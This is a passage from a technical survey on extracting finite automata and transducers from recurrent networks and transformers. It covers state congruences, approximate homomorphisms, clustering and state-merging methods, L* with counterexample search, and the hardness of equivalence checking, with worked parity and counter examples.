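Reading a table off a network requires deciding which activation vectors count as the same state. However the vectors are grouped, the groups form a deterministic machine only if, for each input symbol, the network sends all the vectors in a group to the same group and gives the same output for each of them. For the states of a Mealy machine, a grouping with both properties is called a congruence. *On the Finiteness Problem for Automaton (Semi)groups* (2011) defines the Nerode equivalence as the coarsest congruence. Partition refinement computes this equivalence.

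The parity network has the activation vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose a researcher can observe only unit $u$ and groups the vectors by its value:

| Group | Activation vectors | Next group on 0 | Next group on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = 0$ | (0, 0) | $u = 0$ | $u = 1$ |
| $u = 1$ | (1, 0), (1, 1) | $u = 0$ or $u = 1$ | $u = 1$ |

On 0, the network leaves (1, 0) unchanged but sends (1, 1) to (0, 0), so one entry has two successors. This happens even though the network is deterministic, because $u$ alone doesn't determine whether the count is odd. The entry shows where that missing information affects the transition.

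A relation like this also permits sequences that never occur in the network. For example, it allows the string 100 to end in the group $u = 0$, since each 0 may lead there. In the network, the first 1 leads to (1, 0), and the 0s that follow don't change that vector.

Splitting the group $u = 1$ by where input 0 leads separates (1, 0) from (1, 1) and gives a deterministic machine with three states. Grouping by $u - v$ instead gives the minimal machine, because it puts (0, 0) with (1, 1), and each input takes both vectors to the same group. With only three vectors the splitting must end, but with continuous activations each new group may contain vectors that must be separated later.

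### Homomorphisms

A homomorphism from a machine $M_1$ to a machine $M_2$ is a map $\phi$ from the states of $M_1$ to those of $M_2$ that takes the start state to the start state and satisfies, for every state $q$ and symbol $a$,

$$\phi(\delta_1(q,a)) = \delta_2(\phi(q),a), \qquad \gamma_1(q,a) = \gamma_2(\phi(q),a)$$

Taking a step in $M_1$ and then applying the map $\phi$ gives the same state as applying $\phi$ and then taking the step in $M_2$. In the four-state counter, the map sends $q_0$ and $q_2$ to Even, and $q_1$ and $q_3$ to Odd. The same definition applies if $M_1$ is a recurrent network and $\phi$ maps activation vectors to states.

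A homomorphism guarantees that the two machines give the same outputs on every string. For recurrent networks a near converse also holds, which limits what finding a homomorphism can prove. Suppose a network agrees with a minimal machine on all strings. If two histories lead to the same activation vector, their future outputs are the same, so they belong to the same class. Mapping each reachable vector to the class of its histories is therefore a homomorphism, however tangled the arrangement of the vectors. It would be more informative to find that the map is simple, for instance that flat boundaries separate the vectors that belong to different states.

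Llarena studied six types of very small networks, some trained and some built by hand, on parity and two easier tasks, and reported that their activations were homomorphic to the task's automaton. The argument above predicts this for the recurrent networks, which made no errors on any of the data. The feedforward networks have no sequence of updates to compare with transitions, so Llarena first rewrote their computations as a series of small steps, which makes the homomorphism partly a product of the rewriting.

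### Approximate homomorphisms

Few trained networks match a machine exactly, so a definition that tolerates errors would be useful. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, provides one for machines with random transitions. Let $\kappa(s', o \mid s, a)$ be the probability that state $s$ and input $a$ lead to state $s'$ with output $o$. If the two machines share their inputs and outputs, $\phi$ is an $\varepsilon$-homomorphism if

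$$\lVert \phi_*\kappa_1(\cdot,\cdot \mid s,a) - \kappa_2(\cdot,\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\rVert_{TV} \le \varepsilon$$

for every state $s$ and input $a$, with the same limit on the difference between the starting distributions. Here $\phi_*$ means adding up the probabilities of all the states that $\phi$ maps to the same state. The subscript TV stands for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is an exact homomorphism.

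Cifuentes proves that if $T_1$ maps to $T_2$ with error $\varepsilon_1$, and $T_2$ to $T_3$ with error $\varepsilon_2$, then $T_1$ maps to $T_3$ with error at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. Errors also build up over time. If $\phi$ reaches every state of the second machine, the two machines' distributions over output strings differ by at most $(n+1)\varepsilon$ after $n$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 0.101 after 100 steps, but after 1,000 steps it exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the difference. Cifuentes also gives a pair of small machines whose long-run difference is as large as possible, however small $\varepsilon$ is, so the problem is not just a weakness of the proof.

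The definition can't distinguish a deterministic table that is slightly wrong from one that is completely wrong. A deterministic machine gives probability 1 to a single combination of next state and output. Two such distributions are either identical or at distance 1, so any $\varepsilon$ below 1 requires an exact match. A thousand-row table with one wrong entry therefore has the same $\varepsilon$ as a table that is wrong everywhere. Cifuentes lists as future work a version that permits complete failure on a small set of states.

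With random transitions, the minimal machine also need not be unique. Cifuentes describes a process that first outputs a marker, then a random bit, and then repeats that bit forever. One machine for this process has three states and chooses the bit during the first step. Another draws two bits during the first step, and the next input determines which one it uses. Their outputs have the same probabilities, but no machine with the same behaviour is a simplification of both. If the second machine has drawn 0 and 1, its next output is 0 on one input and 1 on the other, and no state of the three-state machine behaves like that. The minimal machine is unique again if states are not allowed to carry information about the future that the observed history lacks, as in the causal states used for stochastic processes.

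### Looking for the minimal automaton inside recurrent networks

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked in *Representing Formal Languages* whether a simple function maps the activation vectors of trained recurrent networks to the states of the minimal automaton. They generated about 500 random regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states, and trained one network per language to accept or reject strings. Each training set had 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. They made the other half by swapping or shuffling the characters of valid strings, so that the network could not reject them merely because they looked very different from valid ones.

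They then ran each network and its automaton side by side and trained a decoder, a classifier that predicts the automaton's current state from the network's activation vector. Some decoders were linear, with flat boundaries between the states, and others were nonlinear, including small neural networks. The nonlinear decoders had no significant advantage. But neither kind was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata grew.

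Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks did not distinguish all the states, so they tried merging some. At each step they tested every pair of states, kept the merger that made decoding most accurate, and continued until only two "superstates" were left. Any merger makes decoding easier because it leaves fewer possible answers, so they compared their mergers with random ones. Theirs reached 90% accuracy in fewer steps. In a language of simple email addresses, two mergers were enough. One joined two states that both read a run of the letters a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the mergers mostly joined states that occur at the same position in the string.

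They also measured how well the map preserved transitions. For each step, they decoded the activation vector, applied the automaton's transition, and checked whether the result fell in the superstate decoded from the network's next vector. Unlike Cifuentes's $\varepsilon$, this score is an average over the steps in the data, so a few bad transitions lower it only slightly. It was also high after relatively few mergers.

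The merged machine is coarser than the minimal automaton, whereas the machine that van Rossem and Saxe extracted was finer. A finer machine has a homomorphism to the minimal one and loses nothing. Merging two states of a minimal automaton always loses something, because some continuation is accepted from one state and rejected from the other. The merged machine is generally nondeterministic, and it accepts every string in the language along with others outside it.

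Michalenko and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned an abstraction of the automaton, using the same region of activation space for a pattern wherever it occurs. That can't be the whole explanation if a network is always right. If it gave the same vector to histories from both of the merged email states, its outputs for them would match after every continuation, and for some continuation one of those outputs would be wrong. Either the networks made such errors, which is possible because they only had to reach a certain accuracy, or the vectors differed and the decoders did not detect the difference. Testing each network on the strings that separate the merged states could show which happened.

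## Building a transducer from a network's internal activations

Michalenko and colleagues knew the minimal automaton of each language before they looked for it in a network. In most cases the automaton is unknown, and a researcher has to build one from the network itself. The usual procedure is to run the network on many strings, record its activation vector after every symbol, sort the vectors into classes, and count which class follows which for each input symbol. The classes become the machine's states, and the counts determine its transitions. The researcher then resolves any conflicts and minimises the machine. Published methods differ mainly in how they sort the vectors and resolve conflicts.

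### The procedure on a small network

The parity network in the first section has hard thresholds, so it only ever holds three different vectors. A smooth version is closer to a trained network. Let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $s_t = u_{t-1} - v_{t-1} + x_t$, and replace the two thresholds with

$$u_t = \sigma(6(s_t - 0.5)), \qquad v_t = \sigma(6(s_t - 1.5))$$

Both units still start at 0, and the read-out is odd if $u - v$ is above 0.5. The simplest discretisation calls a unit high if its value is at least 0.5 and low otherwise. On the string 110101 this gives:

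| Symbol read | Activation vector (u, v) | Class | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | (0.00, 0.00) | low, low | even |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.05) | high, low | odd |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.92) | high, high | even |
| 0 | (0.07, 0.00) | low, low | even |
| 1 | (0.97, 0.07) | high, low | odd |
| 0 | (0.92, 0.03) | high, low | odd |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.91) | high, high | even |

All seven vectors are different, but they fall into three classes. This string covers only four of the six combinations of class and symbol. Adding the strings 0 and 111 supplies the other two:

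| Class | Output | Next class on 0 | Next class on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low (start) | even | low, low | high, low |
| high, low | odd | high, low | high, high |
| high, high | even | low, low | high, low |

No entry has two successors, so there are no conflicts. The first and last rows have the same output and the same successors. Minimisation merges them, and the result is the parity checker.

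Conflicts appear if the classes are too coarse. A method that allows only two classes may merge "high, low" and "high, high" because their vectors are close. Input 0 then has two possible successors from the merged class, as with the group $u = 1$ in the third section. On random strings the network spends twice as much time in "high, low" as in "high, high", so a majority vote keeps the transition back to the same class. The resulting machine has two states, like the parity checker, but it outputs odd forever after the first 1 and is wrong on about half of long strings. Splitting the class and counting again recovers the correct three-state machine. Grouping vectors by distance alone could not have found the parity checker directly, because its Even state consists of the two groups that are farthest apart.

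### Grids and clusters

The high/low rule is a grid with two levels. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the general form, which divides each unit's range into $q$ equal intervals, so a network with $d$ units has $q^d$ cells. For eight units, this is 256 cells with two levels and 6,561 with three. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the original demonstration used networks with eight hidden values, while current networks have hundreds or thousands. Even 100 units with two levels give about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ cells. A researcher only has to list the cells the network visits, but a finer grid spreads the same recorded vectors over more cells, which leaves fewer observations per transition.

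The choice of grid can also change which automaton is extracted. In the report version of their work, *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time*, Omlin and Giles note that their algorithm can extract different automata from the same network, all consistent with the training set, so they compare how well these automata generalise.

Clustering places the boundaries according to the data. The most common algorithm, k-means, starts with $k$ centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The number of classes no longer grows with the number of units, but someone has to choose $k$, and *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* warns that a $k$ that is too small can greatly affect the result.

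The method relies on the hypothesis that the activation vectors of a network trained on a regular language form clusters, which Marzouk (2020) calls long-standing in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*. *Automaton extraction algorithms* records that Kolen strongly criticised such methods in 1994. One objection to them is that discretisation can create a machine that is not in the network.

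Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, tested k-means on the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of small regular languages over the letters a and b. They used 20 clusters and decided by majority vote whether each cluster accepts and where each symbol leads from it. After minimisation, this gave the correct automaton for six of the languages. The seventh consists of strings with a run of b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, where any run may be empty. For this language, k-means produced a single-state machine, which can only accept every string or reject every string, and it classified 57% of the test strings correctly.

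### Merging the states of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis's own method does not need the number of states in advance. It starts from a prefix tree, which has a separate state for every prefix of the recorded strings, and attaches to each state the network's activation vector and its decision to accept or reject. It then merges two states if their decisions are the same and their vectors point in nearly the same direction:

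$$\cos(h_1, h_2) > 1 - \kappa$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, and $\kappa$ is a small tolerance, usually 0.01. The merged state keeps the transitions of both states. Merging creates loops, so the machine can process strings that were not in the tree. Minimising the tree alone would not make this possible, because minimisation preserves the tree's answer on every string, and the tree rejects every string it has not stored.

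The condition on decisions matters because the cosine ignores vector length. In the smooth parity network, the vectors (0.07, 0.00) and (0.97, 0.07) have a cosine above 0.99, although one stands for Even and the other for Odd. They stay separate only because their outputs differ.

Merrill and Tsilivis trained networks with 100 recurrent units, then built each tree from 300 strings of 10 symbols. They recovered the correct automaton in every run for the first six Tomita languages and in three of five runs for the seventh, where mean accuracy was 99.62%. For the language of repeated ab, a tolerance of $\kappa = 0.5$ merged so many states that the machine accepted only the empty string. A very strict tolerance gave a correct machine with many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states.

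Merging states can leave a state with two successors for the same symbol. Merrill and Tsilivis can allow this because their machines are acceptors, which always have a deterministic equivalent. A method meant to produce a deterministic transducer has to resolve such conflicts another way.

### Splitting states only where they cause ambiguity

Henrik Jacobsson's algorithm CrySSMEx (2006) begins with a one-state machine and splits that state only as far as the network's behaviour requires. The original version extracts Mealy machines. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici adapted it to Moore machines in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*.

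In each round, the algorithm finds states whose vectors lead to different outputs. It labels each of these vectors with its output and splits the state to separate vectors with different labels. If a state determines the output but not the next state, the algorithm picks the input symbol whose next state is most uncertain and uses that next state as the label. After splitting, it merges states that the data give no reason to distinguish, and it stops when every transition is deterministic. On the smooth parity network, splitting by output would separate the odd vectors from the even ones, which would already produce the parity checker. This is possible because the algorithm groups vectors by the outputs and next states they lead to, whereas k-means uses only the distance between them.

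Missing observations complicate the merging step. If no transition from state B on a certain symbol has been observed, B may look equivalent to both A and C, even though A and C clearly differ. Jacobsson's original version merged only states that were equivalent to exactly the same set of states. The Moore version merges all three, which is riskier because a state with no recorded transitions looks equivalent to every state with the same output, so merging could undo splits that the machine needs.

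Jacobsson and colleagues applied the method to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in artificial English sentences. The connections among these units were random and untrained. During training, words for women and girls appeared only as subjects and words for men and boys only as objects. The 200 test sentences reversed these roles, as in "boys that see girl like woman". The network still made only grammatical predictions, and the researchers extracted machines from it to show how.

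The first useful machine had five states, one for each kind of word the network predicted. It showed that the network uses a simple strategy. After a noun, it almost always predicts "that", which is grammatical whether the noun is male or female. The next machine had seven states and also tracked whether the first noun was singular or plural. The algorithm needed 38 rounds to reach a deterministic machine. The later machines matched the network more closely but were very difficult to read, because they needed many states to predict which of several grammatical words the network would prefer. The five-state machine is easier to read but allows a few predictions that the network never makes, such as the sentence ending after its first "woman".

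### Inputs that are not symbols

All these methods assume a finite input alphabet, but a component deep inside a network receives vectors. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends state merging to such inputs. Its interval lattice automata label each transition with a range of numbers, or with a box (one range per dimension) if the input is a vector. The researcher first divides the input space into finitely many regions, such as positive and negative numbers. If each recorded sequence begins with 1.4, 1.9, 2.3 or 3.39, all positive, the tree gets a single first transition labelled "1.4 to 3.39". Each state also has a box that contains all the activation vectors recorded there. The algorithm merges states if they produce the same decision and the centres of their boxes point in similar directions.

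Dividing the input space into regions is also a discretisation, and it can be too coarse, like the alphabet without an apostrophe in the second section. Slimi and colleagues suggest checking whether the network ever gives different answers to two sequences that pass through the same regions and, if it does, starting again with finer regions.

Slimi and colleagues replaced the letters of the Tomita languages with ranges of numbers, so that the first language, for example, contains all sequences of numbers between 0 and 10. On all seven languages, the extracted automaton agreed with the network on every test sequence and had as many states as the automaton for the original language. These figures replace those of an earlier workshop version, which contained implementation errors. The automaton accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepts, but merging may make it accept sequences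 that the network rejects. With too few recordings, it may also reject valid sequences, such as one that starts with 0.5, which lies outside the range in the example. So far, they have applied the method only to acceptors for simple artificial languages.

### Transducers for spelling, pronunciation and word forms

Ginn and colleagues apply extraction to three language tasks. Inflection turns a dictionary form and a list of grammatical tags into a word form, so "run" with the tags for third person singular present becomes "runs". Pronunciation turns spelling into phonetic symbols, and normalisation turns historical spellings into modern ones, such as "thaire" into "their".

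#### From word pairs to a machine

The data consist of whole words, so the first step is to work out which input letter produces which part of the output. The alignment algorithm starts with an initial alignment for every pair of words and counts how often each letter is aligned with each output symbol across the training set. It then repeatedly realigns one word at a time, favouring matches that are common in the other words. When "run" becomes "runs", the final s has no matching input letter. A transition that reads nothing could make the machine nondeterministic, so the algorithm attaches the s to the neighbouring n, which then produces "ns".

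The second step trains a one-layer Elman network on the aligned data. At each position, it has to predict the output for the next input symbol:

$$p(y_{t+1}) = \text{softmax}(W_y\,[h_t;\, x_{t+1}])$$

The square brackets join the two vectors end to end, $W_y$ is a weight matrix, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. This has the form of a Mealy machine's output function, with the activation vector $h_t$ as the state and $x_{t+1}$ as the symbol. Ginn and colleagues expected this objective to be necessary for clear clusters, but they found no clear trend when they tried two other objectives on four datasets.

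The training also penalises the spectral norm of the weight matrices that update the activation vector. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If one step of the network multiplies the distance between any two vectors by at most $L$, then reading the same $n$ symbols multiplies it by at most $L^n$. With $L = 0.9$, at most about 0.5% of the original distance remains after 50 symbols. Vectors then settle into tight groups, which helps clustering, but the effect of early symbols also fades, so a network with $L$ below 1 could not track parity through a long run of 0s. The penalty only discourages large values, so the network can still preserve some distances if the task requires it. Ginn and colleagues say that the penalty made extraction more robust, but none of their published ablations (experiments that leave out one component) removes it.

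Next, they run the network on the training strings and on artificial ones, because the finished transducer can only process strings whose transitions it contains. For inflection, they combine known words with new tags. For the other tasks, they generate strings of up to six symbols from letter sequences in the training data. Leaving out the artificial strings lowered accuracy by up to eight points on the inflection and pronunciation datasets they tested.

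They then apply k-means with at least 50 clusters and count the transitions. If a cluster has two or more frequent transitions for the same symbol, with different outputs or different destinations, they train a classifier to separate the vectors by which transition they take. Each group becomes a new state. This can create conflicts in states that led to the old cluster, so the algorithm checks those again. It discards conflicting transitions that are rarer than a threshold. Finally, it removes unreachable states and minimises the machine.

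#### Results

Ginn and colleagues compare their transducers with two versions of OSTIA, a classical algorithm that builds a prefix tree from word pairs, moves each output as early as possible, and merges states unless a training example forbids it. For inflection, they also compare them with transducers that linguistics students wrote by hand, at roughly 40 hours each. The table gives the share of unseen words for which the whole output was correct, for a selection of languages:

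| Task | Language | Ginn and colleagues | Better OSTIA version | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Chewa | 0.993 | 0.618 | 1.000 |
| Inflection | Tajik | 0.938 | 0.000 | 0.938 |
| Inflection | Cebuano | 0.865 | 0.135 | 0.865 |
| Inflection | Swahili | 0.526 | 0.569 | 1.000 |
| Inflection | Ingrian | 0.438 | 0.009 | 0.929 |
| Inflection | Tagalog | 0.383 | 0.019 | 0.778 |
| Pronunciation | Romanian | 0.598 | 0.298 | – |
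| Pronunciation | French | 0.200 | 0.098 | – |
| Pronunciation | Korean | 0.057 | 0.033 | – |
| Normalisation | Slovenian | 0.801 | 0.644 | – |
| Normalisation | Icelandic | 0.507 | 0.581 | – |
| Normalisation | German | 0.214 | 0.251 | – |

On inflection, the method beats OSTIA in 21 of the 22 languages with published results, all except Swahili. It ties with the hand-built transducers on Tajik and Cebuano, though the Tajik test has only 16 words. The results omit the two largest inflection datasets, Sanskrit and Mezquital Otomi.

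In predicting pronunciation, the method beats OSTIA on all 15 languages, but its best score is below 0.6. Ginn and colleagues attribute the low scores to the network reading from left to right. The c in "cat" and the c in "cent" sound different because of the letter that follows, but the network has to output a sound before reading that letter. To address this, the alignment could delay the output by one letter, or a second network could read the word from right to left.

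In normalisation, the method wins on four languages and loses to OSTIA on German, Portuguese and Icelandic. Some of the wins are modest. For example, copying every Slovenian word unchanged already scores 0.754. The main results give 0.579 for Swedish, but the ablations list 0.539 for the same method and 0.579 for a network trained with a different objective.

The extracted machines are also large. The Cebuano transducer has 280 states, while the hand-built one reaches the same accuracy with 30.

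These scores measure how well the machine performs the task, not how well it agrees with a network. They compare the machine's outputs with the correct words, and the transitions from training strings also carry the correct outputs, even where the network predicted something else. The machine may therefore be right where its network is wrong, as in the experiment by Giles and colleagues. The published results don't include a count of how often the two differ on the same unseen words, which would measure agreement. The network's training was also altered, which, as the first section noted, weakens the evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

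### States that merge during training

The parity experiment by van Rossem and Saxe is better evidence about ordinary networks, because they trained their recurrent networks without a penalty that favours finite machines. To extract a machine, they treated nearby activation vectors as the same state and took the outputs from the network's read-out. As the third section described, the machine first grew into a tree, and then its states began to merge. Van Rossem and Saxe also derived when merging should happen.

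They consider two histories whose vectors are already close, and treat the vectors and the later outputs as quantities that training can adjust freely. This ignores most of the network's structure, but it leads to an exact formula for the squared distance at the end of training:

$$\lVert dh \rVert^2 = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}$$

$B$ is zero only if the correct output is the same for both histories after every continuation in the training data. $A$ is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations. The histories merge only if $B$ is zero and $A$ is negative, in which case the distance ends at zero. If $B$ is zero and $A$ is positive, the distance ends at $A$, and if $B$ is not zero, the distance stays positive.

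For a network with small initial weights, they estimate that the second case requires

$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, $n$ is the length of the shortest one, and $m$ is the length of the shorter history. $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the network. One step of the untrained network multiplies distances by $G < 1$ on average. With $G = 0.5$ and $n = 0$, the right-hand side is $N \cdot 2^m$, so it doubles with every symbol added to the shorter history. This explains why pairs with a short history tended not to merge. The formula also predicts that more data and smaller initial weights make merging easier.

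Van Rossem and Saxe's experiments showed a sharp boundary of this kind. They varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights. Every network learned its training set, but accuracy on 30 strings of 100 symbols jumped from 0.5 (chance) to 1.0 once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. At the same boundary, enough states merged to turn the extracted machine from a tree into a finite machine.

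A tree doesn't define outputs for strings longer than its branches. Once every transition leads to an existing state, the machine can process longer strings without needing new states. Suppose each state lies on the path of some training string, the network's output there is correct, and only histories with the same parity have merged. Then each state represents one parity, and each transition leads to a state with the correct parity. The machine is therefore a parity checker with redundant states, and it gives the right answer for strings of any length.

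The argument strictly requires merged vectors to be identical, since a tiny difference could grow over thousands of steps. Van Rossem and Saxe tested strings of up to 10,000 symbols, and the error went to zero on these too. They found similar results on tasks from randomly generated automata and with a different activation function.

Their theory also offers an explanation for why the tree comes first. If training moves one history's vector faster than another's, the distance between the two vectors can grow before it shrinks, even when both histories require the same outputs. The machine extracted from a network trained on a given task can therefore look very different depending on when in training it is extracted.

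Merrill and Tsilivis found that merging continued after a network had learned its task. Their networks classified strings of twice the training length perfectly after one or two passes through the data, but for six of the seven languages, the number of states before minimisation tended to keep falling as training went on. For the one language they examined most closely, the correct automaton could be extracted from much less data after 20 passes than after two.

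## Building a transducer from inputs and outputs alone

The methods in the previous section all start from recorded activation vectors. A researcher can also build a machine without looking inside the network, by running the network on chosen strings and noting the outputs. The standard algorithm for this is L\*, which Angluin (1987) introduced for acceptors in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*.

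L\* uses two kinds of query. In an output query, usually called a membership query for acceptors, the algorithm submits a string and receives the output at the string's last symbol. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete machine and either learns that the machine is right or receives a counterexample, a string on which the machine gives the wrong output. To apply L\* to a single neuron, one answers each output query by running the network on the string and comparing the neuron's last value with the threshold.

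### The observation table

L\* stores the outputs in an observation table with a row for each history $s$ and a column for each continuation $e$. The entry $T(s,e)$ is the last output on the string $se$. In the third section, two histories were equivalent if no continuation could separate them. L\* can only try some continuations, so it treats two histories as equivalent if their rows are the same.

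For a Mealy machine, the first columns are the single input symbols. For a Moore machine, the first column is the empty string, which gives the output of the state itself. The upper part of the table holds a set of chosen histories, and the lower part holds each of these extended by one symbol. The table defines a machine once it has two properties:

- It is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. Otherwise some transition would lead to a state that the machine lacks, so L\* moves the history with the new row to the upper part.
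- It is consistent if any two upper histories with the same row still have the same row after one more symbol, whichever symbol that is. Otherwise a state would have two successors for one symbol, so L\* adds a column that separates the two histories.

The conjectured machine has one state for each distinct upper row, and its start state is the row of the empty string. When it reads $a$ in the row of $s$, it outputs $T(s,a)$ and moves to the row of $sa$.

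### A run on a four-state counter

Take the counter from the third section that outputs yes if the number of 1s so far is a multiple of four, and no otherwise. L\* has access only to its outputs. It starts with the empty history $\varepsilon$ and the columns 0 and 1. The history 1 has the row "no, no", which the upper part lacks, so L\* moves 1 up and adds its extensions 10 and 11:

| History | 0 | 1 |
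|---|---|---|
| ε (upper) | yes | no |
| 1 (upper) | no | no |
| 0 | yes | no |
| 10 | no | no |
| 11 | no | no |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two upper rows differ. The conjectured machine has two states. It outputs yes until the first 1 and no from then on.

The string 1111 is a counterexample, since the counter outputs yes at the end and the conjecture outputs no. L\* adds this string and all its prefixes to the upper part. The histories 1 and 11 both have the row "no, no", but one more 1 leads to "no, no" from the first and to "no, yes" from the second. The table is therefore inconsistent. The difference appears in column 1 after reading a 1, so L\* adds the column 11:

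| History | 0 | 1 | 11 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε (upper) | yes | no | no | $q_0$ |
| 1 (upper) | no | no | no | $q_1$ |
| 11 (upper) | no | no | yes | $q_2$ |
| 111 (upper) | no | yes | no | $q_3$ |
| 1111 (upper) | yes | no | no | $q_0$ |
| 0 | yes | no | no | $q_0$ |
| 10 | no | no | no | $q_1$ |
| 110 | no | no | yes | $q_2$ |
| 1110 | no | yes | no | $q_3$ |
| 11110 | yes | no | no | $q_0$ |
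| 11111 | no | no | no | $q_1$ |

This table is closed and consistent, and its machine is the four-state counter. The whole run needed the outputs for 28 different strings.

Histories with different rows have different futures, so the table never has more distinct rows than the minimal machine has states. Each counterexample adds at least one distinct row, so L\* must finish if the behaviour is regular. Fica and Otop note that its running time is polynomial in the number of states and the total length of the counterexamples. Finding the smallest acceptor that fits a fixed list of examples is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. L\* avoids this difficulty because it can choose which strings to test.

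### Why the equivalence query is hard

Running the network on a string answers an output query, but no single run can answer an equivalence query, because the machine and the network might differ on an untried string.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how hard this question is for networks with one hidden layer. These networks give every string a weight, the product of their next-symbol probabilities. In the first group of results, the units use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and calculate with exact fractions of unlimited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every probabilistic finite automaton, whether the two give the same weight to every string.

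The proof uses the fact that such a network can simulate any computer program, with one unit staying at 0 until the program stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this unit to the output so that the network outputs the same weights as a fixed one-state automaton while the program runs. The two are then equivalent only if the program never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. No algorithm can compute a distance between the two models either, since a distance of zero would mean they are equivalent.

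The theorem concerns weights, but the same construction works for acceptors. The network accepts a string if the program has stopped by the end of the string. If the network is equivalent to the automaton that rejects every string, then the program never stops.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that if a network's string weights form a probability distribution, an algorithm can decide whether the network and a probabilistic automaton ever assign a string probabilities that differ by more than $c$. This holds for any computable activation function. The algorithm goes through the strings one by one until those it has checked account for at least $1 - c$ of the total probability in each model. Each remaining string has probability at most $c$ in both models, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than $c$.

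This search can take extremely long. Even for strings up to a given length, deciding whether the models differ by more than $c$ on any of them is NP-hard, and this holds for LSTMs and for networks with finite precision too.

### Random testing

The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is to run the machine and the network on random strings and accept the machine if they never differ. Angluin later adapted a criterion by Leslie Valiant (1984) that gives such tests a guarantee. One first chooses a probability distribution $D$ over strings. Suppose the machine is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the strings from $D$. The probability that $m$ independent strings all miss the errors is then at most

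$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

L\* may test many conjectures, and each test is another chance to accept a bad one. To keep the total risk below $\delta$, one allows a risk of $\delta/2^i$ in round $i$, since these risks add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon m}$ equal to $\delta/2^i$ gives the sample size:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

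For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, this is 530 strings in the first round and 1,154 in the tenth. If a machine passes, then with at least 99% confidence it is wrong on at most 1% of the strings from $D$, whatever the size of the network.

The guarantee does not cover other distributions, and even under $D$ it allows rare errors. An error that affects one string in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of going undetected in 530 tests. A uniform distribution is often a poor choice for $D$ because random strings seldom contain much structure. In random strings of letters and brackets, for example, the brackets are hardly ever balanced, so a machine that rejects nearly everything can pass the tests.

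### Using activations to find counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, kept L\* for building the machine but used activation vectors to search for counterexamples. They sort the vectors into a few classes and explore the network from the shortest strings upwards, following the conjectured automaton on the same strings. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

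- The network and the automaton may disagree about a string, which is then a counterexample.
- Two strings may lead to the same class of vectors but to different states of the automaton. L\* conjectures only minimal automata, so some continuation separates the two states. Weiss and colleagues add it to both strings and run the network on the results. If the automaton is wrong about either, they have a counterexample. If it is right about both, the class is too coarse, and they split it.

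Every counterexample is genuine, because the network's own output confirms it. But the search can end without the automaton and the network being equivalent.

The clearest test was on strings of letters and balanced brackets, a language that no finite machine recognises completely. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a similar design) until they made no errors on about 44,600 training strings. Each conjectured automaton handled brackets up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised this depth by one. For the GRU, the first three counterexamples were `))`, `(())` and `((()))`.

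Within 400 seconds, the search reached depth 8 for both networks. L\* with random testing reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM. The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted, even though the GRU had a perfect training score.

Weiss and colleagues also compared their method with the grids and clusters of the previous section. On networks trained on random ten-state languages, their method usually produced automata with 10 or 11 states, which agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings. A grid with two levels per unit didn't yield a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, and although they were usually accurate on the strings they covered, they covered almost no strings of length 1,000. On the bracket networks, k-means with up to 100 clusters produced, at best, a faulty automaton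 for brackets nested to depth 3.

L\* does not tolerate noise, however, because it adds states to account for every irregular output. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the search soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L\* was good at exposing this network's errors but could not summarise its behaviour. After about three minutes, it had built a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

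### Extraction from transformers

Two groups adapted the method to transformers in 2024. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer's decisions and its final activation vectors, then apply the 2018 method to that network. They tested this on transformers trained on 16 regular languages. For eight of these, the extracted automaton agreed with the transformer on every test string.

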